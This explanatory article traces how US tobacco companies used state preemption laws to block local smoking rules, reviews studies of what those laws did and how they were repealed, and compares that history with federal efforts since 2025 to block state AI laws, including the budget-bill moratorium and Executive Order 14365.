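# Tobacco preemption laws as a precedent for blocking state AI regulation

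## How tobacco companies used state law to block local smoking rules

From the mid-1980s, US tobacco companies pressed state legislatures for weak smoking laws that also barred cities and counties from passing stricter ones. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and parts of the technology industry have tried to stop US states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and critics say the method is the same. Whether the tobacco campaign is a sound precedent for judging the AI one depends on what the tobacco companies wanted, what their laws did, and how closely the federal AI proposals match.

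### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government takes away a lower level's power to make or enforce law on a subject. Congress can preempt the states, and a state legislature can preempt its cities and counties. Ceiling preemption forbids lower governments from being stricter than the higher law. For example, Florida's 1985 smoking law barred cities and counties from passing new ordinances on indoor smoking and voided a handful already in force. Floor preemption sets a minimum that lower governments may exceed. For example, California assemblyman Terry Friedman introduced a bill in 1992 that would have banned smoking in all enclosed workplaces and, in its first version, left local councils free to add their own rules.

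Preemption can be express or implied. Express preemption is written into a statute, as in the 1965 federal law on cigarette labels, which bars states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. Preemption is implied when a court infers that the legislature has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for inconsistent local law. Vending-machine companies, often backed by tobacco money, sued several communities that had restricted cigarette machines. Hobart, Shopland and colleagues report in *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control*, part of a National Cancer Institute (NCI) monograph, that most of these suits failed but that some courts agreed that state tax law preempted the local rules. Those rulings look like implied preemption, since a tax statute would not normally mention where a city may allow a vending machine.

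### Why the companies preferred state capitals

In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, warned the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobbying arm, that passive smoking was the most dangerous threat the industry had yet faced. Roper reasoned that the public might tolerate smokers harming themselves but would be less tolerant of harm to people nearby. A 1986 report by the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers. It added that separating smokers from nonsmokers within the same air space, the remedy the industry was about to promote, may reduce exposure but does not eliminate it.

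Local governments quickly passed smoking rules. By the autumn of 1989 they had enacted 397 ordinances limiting smoking in workplaces, restaurants and other places, according to Hobart and colleagues. *Preemption in tobacco control* (1997), a review of state laws and bills, reports that about 1,006 communities had some kind of tobacco ordinance by the end of 1995.

Philip Morris estimated in a 1993 document that smoking bans would cut each smoker's consumption by three to five cigarettes a day, costing manufacturers more than a billion dollars a year in profit. In public, the industry talked about courtesy and freedom of choice.

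The tobacco industry fought local smoking ordinances city by city, with poor results. In 1986 a tobacco executive told a trade journal that the industry had a reasonably good record of defeating state restrictions but a less encouraging one against local measures. The executive said the industry could lose "just as decisively in bits and pieces" as through state or federal law. Peter Hanauer, a lawyer who had helped pass an early ordinance in Berkeley, California, gave the campaigners' explanation that lobbyists could not beat residents whose friends and neighbours on the council listened to them. His account comes from *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), a history of the California fights. Stanton Glantz was a leading campaigner in many of those fights, so the book is partisan, but it quotes at length from company documents made public through litigation.

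Tobacco companies had the advantage in state legislatures. The Tobacco Institute kept contract lobbyists in the state capitals, many of whom also represented banks, restaurants or alcohol companies and could trade support across their clients' bills. When the California Assembly passed an industry-backed preemption bill in 1993, the members who voted for it had received an average of $22,970 each from tobacco interests since 1975, while those who voted against it had received an average of $5,693, according to Glantz and Balbach. These figures do not prove that the money bought the votes, because some of those legislators may have agreed with the industry already. An internal Philip Morris paper from 1996 listed supporting existing friends among the company's reasons for giving.

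### The Accommodation Program

To resist smoke-free rules, the companies offered an alternative they called accommodation, in which smokers and nonsmokers would share a venue with separate sections, signs and ventilation. In the late 1980s the Tobacco Institute considered dropping its opposition to all smoking restrictions and accepting weak ones, but decided against it because it feared drawing attention to the subject. Philip Morris disagreed and ran its own campaign, the Accommodation Program.

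Philip Morris tested the programme in Pittsburgh, which adopted a smoking ordinance in 1987. Hobart and colleagues date the programme to that year. But Samuels, Begay and colleagues (1992), in *Philip Morris's failed experiment in Pittsburgh*, write that the company stepped in after the ordinance had been in force for a year, and according to company documents, the launch was in June 1989. The 1989 date is probably right for the programme itself.

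Philip Morris first held private meetings to sign up restaurants, hotels and taxi firms, then advertised on 50 billboards and in almost every local publication. Participating businesses displayed a red and green sign resembling a yin-yang symbol, with a lit cigarette in the green half and the words "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome" underneath. The ordinance required the usual no-smoking sign in certain areas, and the company presented its own sign as an alternative. About 100 restaurants joined, and the program cost Philip Morris between $2 million and $4 million.

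Philip Morris surveyed Pittsburgh afterwards and judged the campaign a success. Samuels and colleagues call it a failure, because a small group of nonsmokers' rights activists exposed the company's purpose and stopped it from taking over the ordinance's implementation. Both verdicts can be right, since the company lost the argument over the city's law but learned that businesses would put up the signs, and it took the programme to other cities.

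The programme grew into a national operation during the 1990s. SourceWatch's *Accommodation Program*, a wiki page built on company papers, describes free signs and table cards for restaurants, smoking lounges in major airports, and advice to owners to invest in ventilation. Philip Morris stated on the website of a later ventilation scheme that it did not claim to address the health effects of secondhand smoke. But owners who had paid for the equipment had one more reason to oppose a ban. Before the 1996 Olympics, the company designated Atlanta a "Model City of Accommodation". *Smoke Rings*, a study of tobacco and the Games, reports that the company placed its signs in almost 1,000 businesses there.

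The programme also brought Philip Morris allies. Its staff noted that restaurants and hotels were not natural partners, since most sold few cigarettes or none, so the company appealed to their fear of losing customers. The industry had already used this approach in Beverly Hills, California, where in 1987 a public relations firm working for it created a restaurant association to fight the city's smoke-free ordinance. The association announced that business had fallen by 30 per cent, and the council weakened the ordinance; sales-tax records later showed no effect. Tobacco companies went on to fund and work with more than 65 hospitality groups across the country. In New York they built up a minor group, the Empire State Restaurant and Tavern Association, which opposed local ordinances and lobbied for a state preemption bill. The California Restaurant Association, however, supported a statewide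 smoke-free law, largely because its members feared legal claims from employees who had breathed smoke at work.

### From voluntary signs to binding law

All of this was voluntary and did not change the law. A restaurant could take the sign down, and a city council could still ban smoking in every restaurant in town, so the companies needed a state law to prevent local bans.

On 25 January 1994, Philip Morris vice-president Ellen Merlo told a conference of vendors that the company would use the programme "as a tactical weapon" in support of preemptive state laws, in a passage that SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Magazine 890300* reproduces. Those laws would establish smoking areas that no local government could abolish, and the company's regional staff were to lobby legislative leaders in 22 target states. By October, Merlo was describing an "Accommodation/Pre-emption" strategy for all 50 states,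 according to SourceWatch's *1994 Ellen Merlo speech*. Friendly restaurant associations would argue for the laws, and the weak standard in them would consist of separate smoking sections.

Merlo had already drawn up a plan for California, where a colleague had reported that four of the five largest population centres had smoking bans or soon would. In a memo of 12 January 1994 to Geoff Bible, the company's president, which Glantz and Balbach print, Merlo proposed to act on several fronts at once:

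1. Philip Morris would sue San Francisco, with local business people as co-plaintiffs, over whether the city had the authority to ban smoking in workplaces.
2. In the state legislature, friendly members would introduce a flurry of measures to put health campaigners on the defensive, including a call to audit the state's tobacco-tax fund.
3. In smaller cities such as Anaheim and Stockton, the company would promote "smoking accommodation" ordinances.
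4. Three business owners or association members would file a statewide ballot initiative to preempt local law and guarantee accommodation for smokers.

Merlo added that the company would accept a negotiated settlement in the legislature if it included preemption and accommodation. The local ordinances were meant to keep individual towns from going smoke-free until a state law set the rule for all of them.

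### How a preemptive bill worked

The usual bill combined a weak statewide standard with a ban on stricter local laws. One example is AB 996, which passed the California Assembly in 1993 but died in a Senate committee. It would have allowed smoking in any workplace that met an engineering society's ventilation standard. Most building codes in the state already incorporated that standard, so employers would have had little to change. According to its own text, the standard was not strict enough to protect workers from secondhand smoke. The bill also would have required cigarette vending machines to have electronic locks, which had proved ineffective at keeping out minors. It would have barred all future local tobacco laws but let existing ones stand. Legislators who voted for the bill could claim to have voted for smoking restrictions.

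The industry did much of this work through others because its name hurt any cause attached to it. In 1982, a study for the Tobacco Institute found that open industry opposition to nonsmokers' rights laws increased support for them. The best-funded of the resulting front groups (organisations that look independent but that an industry funds or runs) was the National Smokers Alliance. A public relations firm set it up for Philip Morris in 1993 with more than $7 million of the tobacco company's money. The group presented itself as a grassroots body, but Hobart and colleagues report that it collected just under $74,000 in membership dues in 1996, when its receipts exceeded $9 million.

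Tobacco lobbyists also persuaded legislators to insert preemption clauses into genuine tobacco control bills, so that sponsors had to accept the clause or lose the bill. They had many chances to do this because of a federal measure known as the Synar amendment, which required states to ban tobacco sales to minors or risk losing federal grants for treating addiction. Every state needed a compliant law, so the industry offered weak ones that included preemption.

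The most elaborate scheme to pass preemption took place in California in 1991. Willie Brown, Speaker of the state Assembly, had met Philip Morris executives in New York and advised them that preemption would pass only inside a bill that looked like comprehensive tobacco control. He also said the companies should appear to oppose the bill. Michael Kerrigan, head of the Smokeless Tobacco Council, a trade body, described this advice in a memo that June. In July, a California bill was amended to include weak smoking restrictions and a preemption clause from a Tobacco Institute draft. Someone then sent Kerrigan's memo to health charities and newspapers, and the publicity killed the bill.

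Preemption usually came with a weak standard, but Friedman's California bill combined it with a complete ban on workplace smoking, which divided the health groups. Friedman added preemption to win the support of the California Restaurant Association, which wanted one rule for the whole state. The state's main health charities accepted this, reasoning that no city could be stricter than a complete ban. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, a campaigning group, refused because it feared that the industry would weaken the ban in committee and keep the preemption. Friedman tried to guard against this with a clause that would restore local powers if anyone later weakened the ban, but the legislature's own lawyers advised that one legislature cannot bind the next.

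The fear proved reasonable in March 1994, when a Senate committee amended the successor bill, AB 13, to preempt all future local tobacco ordinances and to let restaurants temporarily use ventilation instead of banning smoking. The charities withdrew their support until Friedman had both amendments removed. AB 13 became law in July 1994 with its workplace ban largely intact, and it left cities free to regulate the places it exempted.

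### Proposition 188

Philip Morris meanwhile pursued the ballot initiative in Merlo's plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot Drive Targets Local Smoking Bans* reported in January 1994 that a restaurant owner was the official proponent and a political consulting firm, the Dolphin Group, would run the drive. The measure became Proposition 188 on the November ballot.

Proposition 188 would have permitted smoking in a quarter of a restaurant's dining area, subject to ventilation, and in bars, private offices, ventilated conference rooms, card clubs and racetracks. Owners could still have banned smoking on their own premises. The measure would have overridden every local smoking ordinance in the state, including 85 that required smoke-free workplaces and 96 that required smoke-free restaurants. It would also have barred local councils from passing new ones and required a two-thirds vote of the legislature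 to change the rules. After AB 13 passed, Proposition 188 would have replaced that law too.

Few voters would have learned this from the campaign. The measure's text began with a declaration that existing regulation was inadequate. It put its broad prohibitions first and its broader exceptions near the end, and did not mention preemption until the last line of page nine. Callers for the campaign committee, named Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, asked voters whether they favoured a uniform state law restricting smoking. Those who said yes were posted a petition and a leaflet that described the measure as stricter than 90 per cent of local ordinances. Philip Morris described it to cigarette retailers as a way to protect their sales. The committee submitted 607,000 signatures and needed 385,000.

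After that it avoided publicity. Executives at R.J. Reynolds, a rival company that had doubted the idea, described the plan to colleagues as "a kind of stealth campaign" with no television and 15 million pieces of mail. The committee had an unlisted telephone number and declined to debate. The measure led by 52 per cent to 38 in a mid-July Field Institute poll, but by mid-September voters were evenly split. The health groups' campaign had about $90,000 in hand at the end of that month.

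In October the California Wellness Foundation, a charity, paid for a $4 million advertising campaign that took no side. The advertisements listed the official ballot arguments, their signers and each campaign's main donors, so anyone who saw one learned that tobacco companies were funding the "yes" side. The "yes" committee copied the format for its own advertisements, and the lawsuit that followed brought more coverage. A school vice-principal who had appeared in one of the committee's commercials retracted her endorsement, saying she had not known the measure would overturn 300 local laws. In the last week, the opponents could afford to broadcast commercials with C. Everett Koop, the Surgeon General who had issued the 1986 report.

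Hobart and colleagues report that the companies spent at least $18.9 million on the measure. Voters rejected it by 70.7 per cent to 29.3, according to the official record, *Smoking and Tobacco Products. Local Preemption. Statewide Regulation. Initiative Statute* (1994).

The usual explanation for Proposition 188's defeat is that voters learned who sponsored it, and the industry's own papers support this. In an October analysis, American Tobacco warned that an effective $3 million effort to publicise the sponsorship "virtually dooms our campaign". But this was probably not the only cause. R.J. Reynolds staff had concluded from a June poll that tobacco sponsorship hurt the measure but would not defeat it, and they expected AB 13, the strict state smoking law, to change which voters supported it. In the spring, voters who wanted tougher rules could take Proposition 188 for an improvement, but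 by November they already had a strict state law that they would lose if it passed.

### How far the laws spread

The industry did much better where no one put the question to voters under such scrutiny. Hobart and colleagues call Florida's 1985 law the first preemptive state tobacco control law, but a later study by Mowery and colleagues gives an earlier date for Michigan's preemption clause on restaurants. The available counts of these laws differ in what they cover. The 1990 figures come from the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, through which the national health charities lobbied, and the 1999 figures come from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

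| Date | States | Local rules preempted | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 3 | Any tobacco rules | Surgeon General |
| 1990 | 7 | Indoor smoking | Coalition on Smoking OR Health |
| 1990 | 1 | Youth access to tobacco | Coalition on Smoking OR Health |
| 1998 | 30 | Any tobacco rules | NCI (Hobart and colleagues) |
| End of 1999 | 17 | Indoor smoking | CDC |
| End of 1999 | 22 | Youth access to tobacco | CDC |

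The growth is too large to be explained by differences in how the counts were made, but those differences make its exact size uncertain. Most of it came before 1996. *Preemption in tobacco control* found that state legislators introduced 26 bills containing preemption in that year's sessions and enacted 2 of them. Of the 30 states in the NCI's total, only 14 preempted local indoor smoking ordinances. The total includes Massachusetts because it preempted local rules on the sale of cigarette papers, and it gives the same weight to Oklahoma, which had removed local control over smoking, sales to minors and advertising.

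## What the preemptive smoking laws did, and how they were repealed

Preemption usually stopped cities and counties from passing smoking ordinances because it took away their power to do so. Whether people in those states breathed more smoke as a result is less clear, because some towns would never have acted anyway and state legislatures could still pass strict laws. Only a few studies have tried to measure the effects.

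### Comparing states at one date

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compared states at the end of 2001, when 18 of them preempted local rules on smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. It counted local ordinances and used a Census Bureau survey to measure how many indoor workers had smoke-free workplaces and how many people supported smoking bans. The study adjusted the survey results for the strength of each state's own smoking law, its cigarette tax, its tobacco control spending and its region, and for respondents' age, sex, race and marital status.

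| Outcome, end of 2001 | Preemption states | Other states | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of local ordinances | 34.8 | 80.8 | Above 0.05 |
| Indoor workers with a smoke-free workplace | 69.1% | 72.4% | 0.06 |
| Current smokers who favour indoor bans | 35.6% | 44.1% | 0.02 |
| Former smokers who favour indoor bans | 62.8% | 68.7% | 0.06 |
| Never smokers who favour indoor bans | 72.6% | 77.8% | 0.12 |

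A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if preemption made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, and only the gap among current smokers meets that test. Chance could explain the large gap in ordinances because the numbers varied so widely within each group. California alone had 706 ordinances. North Carolina, a preemption state, had 193 because its legislature had given councils time to act before preemption took effect.

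Even the significant result does not show that preemption changed smokers' minds, because a comparison at a single date cannot establish whether the preemption or the attitudes came first. Tennessee, Virginia and the Carolinas were all among the 18 states, and all grew tobacco. Smokers there may have disliked bans long before their legislatures preempted local ones, and that dislike may have helped the preemption bills pass. Mowery and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause, but they suggest that preemption could have affected attitudes. A local fight over an ordinance brings news coverage and debate, and smokers often come to accept a ban once they have lived with one.

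A more recent comparison found a much larger gap. *An Association Between State Laws Limiting Local Control* (Azagba, Ebling and colleagues, 2024) looked at which cities had a complete smoking ban for workplaces, restaurants, bars or gaming venues as of 2023. The odds that a city had one were 93 per cent lower in preemption states, after adjustment for the make-up of the population. This is good evidence that cities obey preemption laws, but weaker evidence about exposure to smoke, because a city under a strict state law may not need its own ban.

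### Following states over time

*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by following 18 states from 1999 to 2021. All 18 preempted local smoke-free workplace laws at some point, 11 of them throughout and seven for only some of the years. Those seven allowed a comparison of years with and without preemption in the same state.

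The researchers counted the counties in each state where a new local law appeared each year. Preemption was associated with an estimated 0.372 fewer counties per state with new workplace laws each year (p = 0.002), or about one fewer every two years and eight months, and 0.356 fewer with new restaurant and bar laws (p = 0.008). When the researchers used the share of a state's counties instead of the number, the result was still significant for restaurants and bars (p = 0.029) but not for workplaces (p = 0.064).

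The model adjusted for the passage of time and for each state's usual level of activity, but not for the strength of state smoking laws. That matters because several legislatures repealed preemption in the same act that banned smoking statewide, which left towns with less reason to pass their own laws. The sample also includes only states that preempted local laws at some point.

The table shows how many localities passed smoke-free workplace laws in the states that ended preemption during the period. It also includes Mississippi, which Chakraborty and colleagues treated separately.

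| State | Years of preemption, 1999–2021 | New local laws during preemption | New local laws after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1999–2005 | 2 | 27 |
| Louisiana | 1999–2006 | 0 or 6 | 21 or 15 |
| Mississippi | 2000–2007 | 13 | 55 |
| New Jersey | 1999–2006 | 3 | 1 |
| Iowa | 1999–2008 | 0 | 2 |
| Montana | 2005–2009 | 0 | 2 |
| Nevada | 1999–2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhode Island | 2005–2006 | 0 | 0 |

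Illinois is the clearest case of local activity rising after repeal. Louisiana is less clear, because the article's text and its table disagree. If the table is right, the state went from six laws in eight years to 15 laws in the next 15 years, a small rise in the yearly rate. Mississippi had the most new laws, but its preemption covered only government office buildings. Towns there had always been free to ban smoking in private workplaces, so repeal can explain only part of the increase.

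Some localities also legislated while preemption was in force. Among the 11 states that preempted throughout, workplace laws passed in 13 localities in Washington, nine in California, and one each in Connecticut, North Carolina and Utah. Many such laws repeated the state's rules or dealt with places the state law did not cover, such as parks and transit stops. Michigan preempted local rules for restaurants and bars but not for other workplaces. Between 1999 and 2021, 20 localities there passed workplace laws and only two passed restaurant or bar laws. Restaurant bans were often harder to pass than workplace bans in any state, but a gap this wide within one state suggests that preemption had an effect.

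### Oregon's grandfathered towns

Oregon provides the closest thing to a natural experiment. In 2001 its legislature banned smoking in most workplaces but exempted bars, the bar areas of restaurants, bingo halls and bowling centres, under a deal the state's restaurant association had negotiated with the governor. The law barred councils from removing these exemptions but left in place stricter ordinances that some towns had already passed. A bar worker's exposure to smoke then depended on whether the town had acted before the cut-off.

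Stark, Rohde and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of clean indoor air exemptions and preemption policies*, tested the urine of nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers before and after a shift for traces of NNK, a chemical in tobacco that causes lung cancer. Of these workers, 32 were from towns that banned smoking in these venues and 52 were from towns where it was legal. Workers in the towns without bans were more likely to have detectable traces (P = 0.005) and had higher average levels. *Recent Contributions of Air- and Biomarkers to the Control of Secondhand Smoke*, a review of such research, reports that their odds of a detectable level were almost six times as high and that their average level after a shift was double. Each additional hour of reported exposure was associated with a 6 per cent rise.

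This design improves on the national comparisons because both groups worked under the same state law, preemption kept the unprotected towns from catching up, and the outcome was a laboratory measurement of a carcinogen. The towns were not randomly assigned, and those that acted early may have differed in other ways, although it is hard to see what else would put so much more tobacco carcinogen into nonsmokers during a shift. The greater uncertainty is how many of the other towns would have passed a ban if the state had allowed it. The study measured workers' exposure in unprotected towns, without estimating how many of them lacked protection because of preemption.

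Oregon's legislature ended most of the exemptions in 2007. The State of Oregon (2017) reports that the share of workers exposed to secondhand smoke fell by 45 per cent between 2001 and 2015, a period that covers both the weaker and the stronger law.

### California and other strict states

California's 1994 workplace law, AB 13, overrode local rules in the workplaces it covered, but its own standard was a smoking ban, which it extended to bars in 1998. The law therefore complicates the claim that preemption always weakens protection. Researchers disagree on whether to call it preemptive. Chakraborty and colleagues count California as a preemption state throughout, while Mowery and colleagues group it with the states without preemption. Moving California's 706 ordinances to the preemption side of the 2001 comparison would reverse the gap, giving preemption states an average of about 70 local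 ordinances and the other states about 61.

*Inequity in California's Smokefree Workplace Laws* (2020), which Chakraborty and colleagues summarise, identified 16 loopholes in the state law and checked which ones local governments had closed by 2018. On average they had closed six, by restricting smoking in places the law exempted, such as outdoor dining areas, music festivals, taxi stands and shopping streets. Larger, richer, more urban and whiter communities closed more loopholes, and the differences began to narrow only in 2015 or 2016. So even with a strong state standard, people's protection depended partly on whether their local government had the power to add restrictions and used it.

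Other states besides California combine preemption with a strict law. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Smoke-Free States in the United States* (2026) lists 28 states with comprehensive bans covering workplaces, restaurants and bars. Five of the 11 states that preempted local workplace laws throughout 1999–2021 have such a ban: California, Connecticut, South Dakota, Utah and Washington.

Preemption may even have led some states to pass statewide smoking laws. *Political factors affecting the enactment of state-level clean indoor air laws* (Tung, Vernick and colleagues, 2014) studied all 50 states from 1993 to 2010. At any given time, a state with preemption was about 3.3 times as likely to pass a statewide clean-air law as one without, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 9.53). This may be because campaigners who could not get local laws passed sought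 statewide ones instead. In Florida, which had preempted local ordinances since 1985, more than 70 per cent of voters approved a constitutional amendment against secondhand smoke in 2002, though it exempted stand-alone bars.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the common view among health researchers that preemption slowed the spread of smoking laws from towns to states. There is good evidence that preemption held back local laws, but only weak evidence that it delayed statewide ones. The worst outcome was a state that blocked its towns from acting and then took no action itself. JPHMP Direct's *The Consequences of Preemption on Population Health*, a commentary, counts eight such states and calls the result a form of deregulation.

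### The campaign for repeal

Mowery and colleagues write that health groups took several years to agree that preemption was a threat, and that more states passed preemptive laws in the meantime. By 1996 the groups were working together. That March the Coalition on Smoking OR Health fought preemption bills in Missouri. It cited the Smokeless Tobacco Council's 1991 memo as evidence that the industry was running a national campaign (Goodin, *Coalition Denounces Legislation*, 1996). In August a California education project published Carol, Jordan and Pertschuk's *Preemption in Tobacco Control History, Current Issues, and Future Concerns* (1996), which described the threat and ways to counter it. Health groups also formed a "Preemption Strike-force" that year. Campaigners began asking for clauses in state bills that expressly preserved local power.

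Repeal began narrowly in 1997, when Maine removed its preemption of local rules on tobacco displays. In 2002 Delaware became the first state to repeal preemption of local smoking rules, when it adopted a statewide ban that covered restaurants, bars and casinos. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delaware, Florida Move to Restrict Smoking* (2002) called the ban the most stringent in the country and gave the state's high rate of tobacco-related cancer deaths as the motive.

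Between 1999 and 2004, new preemption roughly offset repeals. Delaware repealed its preemption provision and Louisiana repealed part of its own, but Mississippi and Oregon adopted new ones, and in 2003 a New Hampshire court read an ambiguous law as preemptive. The CDC counted 19 states with preemption of local smoking rules at the end of 2004 and saw "almost no progress". Illinois, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon and Iowa then repealed their provisions, and North Carolina did so for some settings. Rhode Island and Montana had written expiry dates into theirs, to coincide with the end of exemptions in their smoking laws. By the end of 2011, the number of states with preemption had fallen to 12.

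Courts also removed preemption in Kentucky and South Carolina, ruling that state statutes many people had read as preemptive did not stop towns from passing smoke-free laws. Mowery had counted South Carolina among 18 preemption states, so councils there may have held back for years from using a power the state had never clearly taken away.

*Preemption in Tobacco Control: A Framework for Other Areas of Public Health* (Crosbie and Schmidt, 2020) reports that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 smoke-free preemption laws. The repealed laws had lasted an average of 11 years. The other 15 were still wholly or partly in force, some after more than 20 years, so the typical preemption law has lasted longer than 11 years.

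Repeal can take a long time. Tennessee preempted local tobacco rules in 1994, and repeated attempts at full repeal failed. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* (Mamudu, Osedeme and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews and meetings with more than 200 people involved in health planning in the state's Appalachian counties. Participants raised preemption without prompting, and some said it was why they could not pass local rules. Most participants already worked in public health, so their views may not be typical. The state later loosened its law, and in early 2026 the city of Gallatin passed a smoke-free ordinance, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation.

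### Where preemption remains

At the end of 2021, 11 states still preempted local smoke-free workplace laws, and Michigan and New Hampshire preempted local rules for restaurants. Tobacco Stops With Me's *Tobacco News and Updates* (2025) reported that the American Lung Association gave Oklahoma a failing grade for smoke-free air in 2025, largely because of preemption.

Colorado repealed its tobacco preemption law in 2019. By 2022, voters there had approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022).

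Preemption of local rules on tobacco sales to young people has grown. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of states barring localities from setting a higher sales age rose from 19 in 2014 to 26 by October 2022. The increase came with laws that raised the age from 18 to 21. Seven states added or expanded preemption when they passed these laws, and none removed it. Altria, the largest US tobacco company, supported state bills of this kind. In eight more states, earlier court rulings suggest that judges might find local rules preempted by implication. The total of 26 may be slightly too high because it includes California, where Dobbs and colleagues concluded from case law that cities can probably set a higher age through retail licences.

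States have also preempted local rules on newer products, with 25 preempting stricter rules on e-cigarettes in 2022. Some towns have found ways around such limits. Massachusetts barred its municipalities from raising the sales age further, so the town of Brookline banned sales to anyone born after a fixed date, which raises the minimum age there every year.

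## Federal attempts to block state AI laws since 2025

Several US states had passed AI laws by early 2025, but Congress had not passed a general one. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. California's AB 2013, also from 2024, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from unauthorised copies of their voices.

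### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The exceptions included laws that made AI easier to deploy and "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single AI out. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Because members were voting on the whole bill, the result is weak evidence of how many of them wanted the moratorium.

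Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the moratorium was unprecedented because it would have removed a very broad category of state law and put nothing in its place. He compared it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Congress deliberately left those matters to the market, but states could still license pilots, zone the land around airports and make airlines pay for damaged luggage.

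Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. Under its rules, senators can strike a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or does so only incidentally. A plain ban on enforcing state laws changes neither. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. States that refused the money could have continued to enforce their AI laws.

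Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors later asked the Senate to drop it. AI companies disagreed. OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March 2025 that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In a New York Times article that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

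Cruz tried to save the measure by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and laws on children's safety online. On 29 June they agreed on a five-year pause that would exempt such laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said almost any law aimed at AI could fail that test. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to strip the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on 1 July.

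The 99–1 vote overstates how many senators opposed federal preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat was against the moratorium, four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and the moratorium could no longer pass, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and Cruz himself voted to strip it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The later attempts at federal preemption would be hard to explain if 99 senators had really rejected it.

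### What "generally applicable" would have meant

When critics warned that the moratorium would block ordinary consumer protection laws along with AI laws, supporters pointed to its exception for generally applicable laws. Lawyers could not say how much the exception would protect. Bullock's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) treats California's SB 53 as the easy case. The law, which the state passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, so a court would probably find that it singles out AI.

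It is less clear whether federal preemption would block Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made such copying easy. A court might spare the law because of its wording or block it because of its purpose. It is also unclear whether preemption would cover older laws that were not written with AI in mind but burden AI more than other technologies. Bullock found no court rulings that settle these questions and expected years of litigation, with different courts reaching different answers.

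A state would have had to decide whether to enforce a law before it knew the answer. That doubt alone could have deterred enforcement, as similar doubt may have deterred South Carolina's councils from passing smoking ordinances.

### The defence bill and the executive order

On 20 November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add AI preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Four days later, when Bullock wrote about the attempt, they had not published the text. Bullock thought it unlikely to succeed because more politicians now opposed preemption that put nothing in place of state law. Outside reconciliation, Republicans also needed at least seven Democratic senators to end debate. The final bill did not preempt state AI laws.

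President Donald Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave federal agencies these instructions:

- The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state AI laws it considered "onerous" within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to federal broadband money left over after the building of networks.
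- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state rules.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

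An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal state laws or forbid states from passing them. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make can preempt state law. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law on those grounds, and the state can defend it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves.

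Colorado's AI Act, which the order criticised, became the main test. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people when AI is involved. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure for a rewrite, but they cannot fully explain it, because the legislature had already postponed the original law in August 2025, before the order was issued.

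On 1 July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Its theory is that a federal regulatory scheme implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's interpretation of the law, which courts need not accept.

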